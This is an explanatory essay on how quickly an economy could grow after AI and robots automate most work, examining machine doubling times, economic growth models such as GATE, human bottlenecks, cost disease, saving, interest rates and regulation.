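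Forethought originally described doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's speed sets no limit for vehicles. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. But he added that the true limit could also be slower, because a fruit fly copies itself quickly but may lack the strength and intelligence to rebuild an economy.

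Animals also have an advantage over industry because their food contains ready-made amino acids and other compounds. A commenter called lorentz manifold estimates that industrial machinery takes around 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, and that machines handle 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At those rates, machines need between four months and three years to process enough energy to make their own weight in new machinery. Animals need only about 1 megajoule per kilogram, which would take 1 to 12 days with the same power. The difference in doubling times between factories and fruit flies may therefore come mostly from their raw materials. Machines that fed on living matter could copy themselves as quickly as animals, but only until they had consumed the biosphere.

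Davidson pointed out that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The commenter replied that duckweed takes 1.3 to 4.5 days, and is helped by having a very simple body and getting its elements from air and water. Industry has to extract metals from rock, which takes much more energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* adds that even the fastest algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Duckweed is good evidence that physics allows sunlight-powered copying within days, but poor evidence that machines that make steel and computer chips could match it.

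### Smaller machines

Non-biological machines might double faster if they were smaller. A robot arm half as long can move its tip at the same speed but has half as far to go. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, copying time is therefore expected to shrink in proportion to a machine's length. By that rule, a machine with a thousandth of the mass, and so a tenth of the length, would copy itself ten times as fast.

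*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* applies this to the Autofac, a design for a 50-kilogram metal shed about a metre across that contains robot arms and machine tools. Its designer started from an ordinary machine shop, which human workers could duplicate in about a year. Running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment would cut that time, but making everything five times smaller would cut it most. Together, these changes brought the estimate down to five weeks. The designer notes that some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, would not speed up when shrunk. Small machines would also have to build larger ones before they could produce full-sized goods. The Autofac has not been built, so its doubling time is an untested calculation.

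Forethought expects the process to end in nanotechnology, molecular-scale machines that could build a wide range of structures. Binder argues that even these would obey the same physics as larger machines. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would need batteries and conductors much like those in his solar design, and would still take weeks to double. If they did all their work where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out the energy supply doubling in several days. It is unknown whether such machines could also make everything else an economy needs.

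## Why do many economists expect slower growth?

Many economists expect slow growth because they doubt that machines will soon do every job, and estimates of growth after full automation can't settle that question. Others accept that AI might take over all work but see reasons for slower growth before or after it does. Fast investment is expensive, tasks that still need people slow the rest, and people want to consume some of what is produced instead of reinvesting it. Of these, consumption matters most once automation is complete. With standard assumptions about saving, it lengthens Binder's headline doubling times by about 60%, to between 1.2 and 1.9 years.

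### Doubts about full automation

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that this meant less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 points, which would still add only about 7% to output over a decade.

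Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. This is a serious weakness, because AI has already improved a great deal. By August 2026, Binder writes, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But the estimate doesn't describe a fully automated economy, so it doesn't conflict with a one-year doubling time under full automation.

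*The AI Industrial Explosion* goes further and argues that any standard prediction of slow growth is implicitly a prediction that full automation won't happen. This describes Acemoglu's estimate well, but it is less fair to economists whose models reach full automation and who disagree about how growth behaves along the way.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth (30% a year or more). They consider most unlikely to be decisive, and take regulation and production bottlenecks most seriously. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Because that estimate requires both events, it implies a higher chance of explosive growth if widespread automation does happen.

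### Why fast investment costs more

Building quickly costs more than building slowly because suppliers can't expand immediately. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. Epoch AI included these costs in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, in which an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing and AI research. More computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing.

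In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the cost of adding ordinary capital is

spending = I + aI²/(2K).

I is the new capital that goes into use in a year, K is the existing stock, and a sets how steeply costs rise. With the default a of one year, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 5% more than it would without adjustment costs, and adding 100% costs 50% more.

An example in Epoch AI's documentation makes these costs look much larger. In the example, a year's spending equals the whole capital stock, and adjustment costs absorb about 70% of the money. By the formula, they would absorb only 27%.

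The next table applies the formula to an economy that reinvests everything and would double its capital every year if there were no adjustment costs. It uses *GATE*'s depreciation rate of 6.5%. The values of a cover the estimates cited in *GATE*, which range from 1 to 3 in a study of British data and from roughly 0.1 to 10 in another study.

| Value of a | Extra cost of doubling capital in a year | Doubling time with adjustment costs |
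|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 38% | 1.3 years |
| 3 years | 114% | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 379% | 2.9 years |

Adjustment costs of the default size therefore add about four months to a one-year doubling time. The largest estimate almost triples the doubling time, but capital would still double far faster than it does today. All these values come from slow-growing economies, and nobody knows whether costs would keep rising with the square of investment if growth were much faster. An economist whose review Epoch AI published calls some of the model's cost assumptions controversial and asks for a better explanation of this formula in particular. Adjustment costs also overlap with the construction lags in Binder's model, so adding both in full would count some of the same difficulty twice.

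GATE treats computing much more harshly. If V is the value of the existing computing hardware and x is the amount added in a year as a fraction of the stock, then with the default settings

spending = V × ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8.

The paper justifies the fourth power by citing the complexity of the chip supply chain and the 1.6–2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. In the model, hardware wears out at 30% a year, so doubling the stock every year means adding about 99% of it each year. Under this formula, adjustment costs make that almost ten times as expensive. Better chips and software offset some of this cost by providing more useful computing for the same money.

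### Growth before full automation

Even with these costs, growth in GATE speeds up well before AI can do everything. The table shows growth in world output at different stages. In the rows with extra frictions, Potlogea and Ho switched on three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks.

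| Stage of automation | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of tasks, default settings | over 20% | under 3.8 years |
| 50–70% of tasks, default settings | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 40% of tasks, extra frictions | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Around full automation, extra frictions | over 30% | under 2.6 years |

The 12% figure matches the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century, but here it applies to the whole world. It is not a forecast of growth after full automation, so it doesn't contradict Binder's one-year doubling time.

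There are good reasons to distrust the model's exact numbers. With the default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors may be spending less because they expect regulation or heavy taxes, or because they can see that the model is wrong in some important way. When Potlogea and Ho made investors in the model uncertain and reduced the rewards to research, investment fell only from 24% of world output to about 15%.

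The model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) does not include robots. The paper acknowledges that software alone can replace workers at every task in the model, although many real tasks would need additional equipment. This makes the model's growth too fast while robots are scarce, but leaving out improvements in other technologies makes it too slow.

Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation. For example, the model's planner stops training new AI systems once they can do everything people do, although better systems might still be valuable. GATE is more useful for judging whether growth could accelerate before full automation than for estimating how fast capital could double afterwards.

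### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti give a different reason for slow growth. In their model, production consists of many tasks that all depend on each other. Machines improve quickly and people slowly, so the tasks that people still do limit total output, however cheap the other tasks become.

These economists find support for their view in American history. Since 1950, the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of workers and everything else combined. But if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, almost none of the productivity growth through 2023 would have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. Better machines raised productivity mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them.

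When Jones and Tonetti extend this process into the future, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output per person is only 4% higher after 20 years than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher after 40 years. Their three simulations include one in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in a finite time, and another in which people always keep a few tasks and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. All three paths look very similar for the first 75 years.

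The slow growth therefore comes from slow automation. Even in the scenario that ends in explosive growth, growth looks ordinary for decades, because machines take over the remaining tasks at a pace based on the past. If AI learned to do all of them within a few years, these results would be of little use for predicting what happened next. The authors describe the numbers as very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they call this the weak link in their results.

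Research could speed growth up if machines also did the work of inventing. Jones and Tonetti mention Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the economists who have highlighted this possibility. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for it:

λ/φ + β > 1.

Here β measures how much output rises when the economy has more machines and AI workers but the same technology. The ratio λ/φ measures how much technology eventually improves when research spending rises, given that new ideas get harder to find. Using estimates from past research, they find that the condition holds if β is above about 0.68. At that value, doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by 60%, and doubling research spending improves technology by about 25%. Together these changes double output (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). With any higher β, output more than doubles, so each round of reinvestment produces faster growth than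 the last.

Weak links also limit research, since an AI that designs experiments instantly may still have to wait for someone to run them. Jones and Tonetti include automated research in their simulations and still find a slow acceleration. Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling time holds technology fixed, so it doesn't depend on faster research.

### What if one task in 20 still needs people?

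In response to the weak-links argument, Binder says workers can move to the tasks that still need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all do that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

The 20-fold figure assumes that the tasks can't substitute for each other at all, which is pessimistic, and that every worker can learn the remaining task, which is very optimistic. The table shows how much each assumption matters by giving the largest possible increase in total work if machines do 19 equally important tasks in unlimited quantities. The figures use *GATE*'s formula for combining tasks, where ρ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A more negative ρ means substitution is harder.

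| Substitution between tasks | Nobody changes jobs | Everyone learns the remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| None | no increase | 20-fold |
| Very little (ρ = −5) | 1.8-fold | 36-fold |
| GATE's default (ρ = −0.65) | 100-fold | 2,000-fold |

If automated work cannot substitute for the human task, growth depends on retraining workers to do that task. For production to double every year, the number of people doing it would have to double every year too. In the United States, with a workforce of about 165 million, around 8 million people would have to change jobs in the first year and 66 million in the fourth. If only a tenth of displaced workers could learn the task, production would grow less than threefold in total.

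Retraining on that scale has no precedent, and *GATE* cites many studies that found workers struggled to move between industries, occupations and regions after large economic shocks. AI instruction could help workers learn manual jobs. Time would also help, because a 20-fold increase takes about nine years in Binder's transition model at today's operating hours. His reply is convincing if the remaining task takes months to learn, but much less convincing if it requires years of training or a rare talent.

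Growth also depends on which tasks remain. For an economy with AGI, the economist Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. A shortage of people who can repair chipmaking machines would hold back all other industries, but a shortage of singers wouldn't slow steel production. The economist who reviewed GATE adds that the relationship between people and AI will probably change as AI improves, so a fixed value of ρ may be misleading.

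### Why GDP could grow slowly while production soars

Suppose factories double their output every year but a concert still needs as many musicians as before. Goods become very cheap compared with concerts, and people may spend a growing share of their income on concerts. When measuring economic growth, statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so growth in factory output would then count for less each year. Economists call the rising relative cost of such services cost disease, or the Baumol effect.

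In the table's example, people start by spending 80% of their income on machine-made goods and 20% on human services. Production of goods doubles every year while services stay constant. When the price of goods falls by half relative to services, people buy about 41% more goods relative to services, so the share of their income spent on goods falls.

| Years | Output of goods | Share of spending on goods | GDP growth rate per year | GDP (start = 1) |
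|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 33% | 0.23 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 11% | 0.08 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 5.0 |

Goods output rises a thousandfold in ten years, but GDP rises only fivefold and then almost stops growing. Factories and weapons are still multiplying quickly, but an economist who looked only at GDP would conclude that the explosion had ended.

This example leaves out spending on new machines, though, which GDP includes. If owners spent 60% of all income on machines and the number they bought doubled every year, those purchases alone would make GDP grow at a rate of about 0.42 a year. A large gap between GDP and physical production can therefore last only if most spending goes to human services, and such an economy wouldn't reinvest enough to double every year. Cost disease is a good reason to expect slower GDP growth in an economy run mainly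 for consumers, but a weaker one in the economy Binder describes.

A preference for human work might not be very strong either. Cunningham (2026) points out that over the last 200 years people have mostly switched from local tailors, musicians, actors and furniture-makers to catalogue furniture, recorded music and television. He argues that demand for human-made goods affects how much income goes to workers, but that output of everything else could still double every year.

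### How much would people reinvest?

The fastest growth rates assume that people consume nothing. Economists usually estimate saving with the Ramsey rule, which compares the benefit of consuming something now with the benefit of investing it and consuming more later.

Investing gives a return of r a year. But if consumption is growing at rate g, people will be richer later, so an additional dollar will be worth less to them. Its value falls at a rate of ηg, where η measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. With η = 1.5, for example, doubling someone's consumption makes an additional dollar worth about a third as much. People are also impatient, and value later consumption less by p a year simply because it comes later. They save until the return just makes up for both effects:

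r = p + ηg, so g = (r − p)/η.

In a fully automated economy, r is the fastest possible growth rate. Binder's headline values for r are 0.59 and 0.95 a year. He finds that with optimal consumption, growth would be 0.32 to 0.57 a year, which gives doubling times of 2.2 to 1.2 years. The formula gives nearly the same growth rates with η = 1.5 and an impatience rate, p, of 0.10 a year. That impatience rate is high, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that rapid growth might bring political instability or a risk of catastrophe, which would make people less willing to wait.

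The next table uses a more ordinary impatience of 5%, the default in GATE, and a range of values for η.

| η | Share of output reinvested, after replacing worn-out capital | Doubling time if r = 0.59 | Doubling time if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92–95% | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 1.5 | 61–63% | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 31–32% | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 | 15–16% | 7.7 years | 4.6 years |

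*GATE* allows values of η from 1 to 6 and uses 1.45. It cites a large survey of past estimates whose average for the United States implies about 1.7. The second row is therefore the most plausible, but the evidence comes from people whose incomes were growing slowly, and nobody has measured how much people save when their income could double in a year.

Low saving today doesn't mean saving would stay low. At a return of only 8% a year, the same formula with η = 1.5 gives growth of 2%, roughly what rich countries achieve now. Full automation would raise the return about tenfold, which would give people much more reason to save.

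Taxes could slow growth considerably. If a government took half of all returns and spent the money on consumption, owners' annual return would fall from 0.59 to 0.295. With η = 1.5 and p = 0.05, the doubling time would then rise from 1.9 years to 4.2. If the government invested the money instead, growth might not slow at all.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a simpler model to ask how much saving explosive growth would take. In their model, output grows more than 30% a year if

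cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output saved. They estimate that an AI worker would cost $15,000, so saving 20% would be enough. But they count only computing. If each worker also needed a quarter of a $100,000 robot, the cost would be $40,000 and the necessary saving rate would double to 40%. Their model also ignores wear, so the real figure would be higher still. That is well above the American investment rate but below China's recent peak.

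Binder argues that even if half of output went to consumption, the economy would double every 20 months. He thinks countries and companies would actually reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. The incentive would be strong, since at a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year, a country that reinvested everything would after five years be more than four times as large as one that started at the same size and reinvested half.

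But rivalry doesn't always lead to high investment. China has invested a much larger share of its output than the United States for years, and Americans haven't matched it. A country with a large lead might also prefer to enjoy it, and voters might not accept years of sacrifice to build factories. Binder's claim is more plausible in an open arms race than as a rule for all countries, and a doubling time of about two years doesn't require it.

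### Who would buy everything?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why consumer demand doesn't limit growth, since companies ultimately produce things for people: "who is buying a car every other day?" Another reader answered that automated factories could keep building more factories whether or not consumers wanted their products. The first replied that humans would no longer control such an economy. The second suggested that arms races, or projects to remake the world for an ideology or religion, could use unlimited output. The first considered these very specific scenarios rather than the normal continuation of today's economy.

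Ordinary demand seems sufficient for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. That doesn't count new things people might want, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. The objection is stronger for later doublings, because people who wanted little more would have little reason to invest for future consumption. Growth would then slow unless governments or companies wanted output for other purposes. In the Ramsey formula, η would rise.

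Another reader asked whether people could afford the products if robots pushed down their wages. Any income workers lost would go to the owners of machines and natural resources, who might buy different things, such as more factories and fewer groceries. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, which would speed up growth. Falling wages are a serious problem for workers, but they give little reason to expect slow growth in physical capital unless poverty leads to unrest or new taxes.

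### High interest rates

The same reader worried that investment in AI would drive up interest rates and ruin people who had lost their jobs and couldn't refinance their debts. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also expects effective interest rates to rise sharply. If the automated economy could grow at a rate of 59% a year, all other borrowers would have to pay about that much in interest.

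The automated sector could keep growing despite high interest rates, because its own high returns would cause them, but those rates would endanger the existing financial system. A homeowner refinancing a $300,000 mortgage at 59% would owe $177,000 in interest in the first year. A promise to pay $100 in ten years is worth about $61 at a 5% rate, but only 27 cents at 59%. Banks and pension funds that held long-term loans at today's rates could fail, and governments would struggle to refinance their debts.

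A financial crisis could delay the first doubling by cutting off credit to builders and their suppliers. The growth models can't show how long the delay would last. Binder's transition model has a planner who never needs a loan, and *GATE* acknowledges that its model can't be used to study prices, wages or interest rates. Investors would partly anticipate the high returns, so interest rates might rise before the machines that would produce those returns existed.

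### Regulation

Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI, robots or construction. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could keep growth below their threshold, but would usually require lasting cooperation between countries and control over many separate companies. They expect this to get harder as AI becomes cheaper to train.

Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the next one. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology, and the temptation would never go away. Moorhouse's interview also covers why competition makes restraint unstable.

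This is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one against expecting ordinary rules in many places to slow growth. Local opposition and courts already delay mines and power lines in countries that have no agreement to hold back. Factories and mines are also much easier to find and inspect than software. The summary of Moorhouse's interview mentions annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation", but Binder's detailed estimate of construction times leaves out permits. A few permissive countries could still grow very fast, as he says, but world output would take longer to double until those countries made up a large part of it.

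### Possible or likely?

Grilo objects that Binder's analyses are little help in judging how likely their outcomes are, and the same is true of most of these models. They assume a planner who wants growth and therefore chooses it, or a household that follows the Ramsey rule and therefore saves for it.

The probabilities that researchers give are therefore personal judgements. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is probably wrong to be nearly certain either way, for example by giving less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance that growth above 30% is possible this century. They are especially puzzled by confident sceptics, because a fairly standard economic model still produced large accelerations with many of the sceptics' objections built in. But economists can accept that result and still expect slow growth if they think the last tasks will be hard to automate or that voters will refuse to let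 the machines spread.
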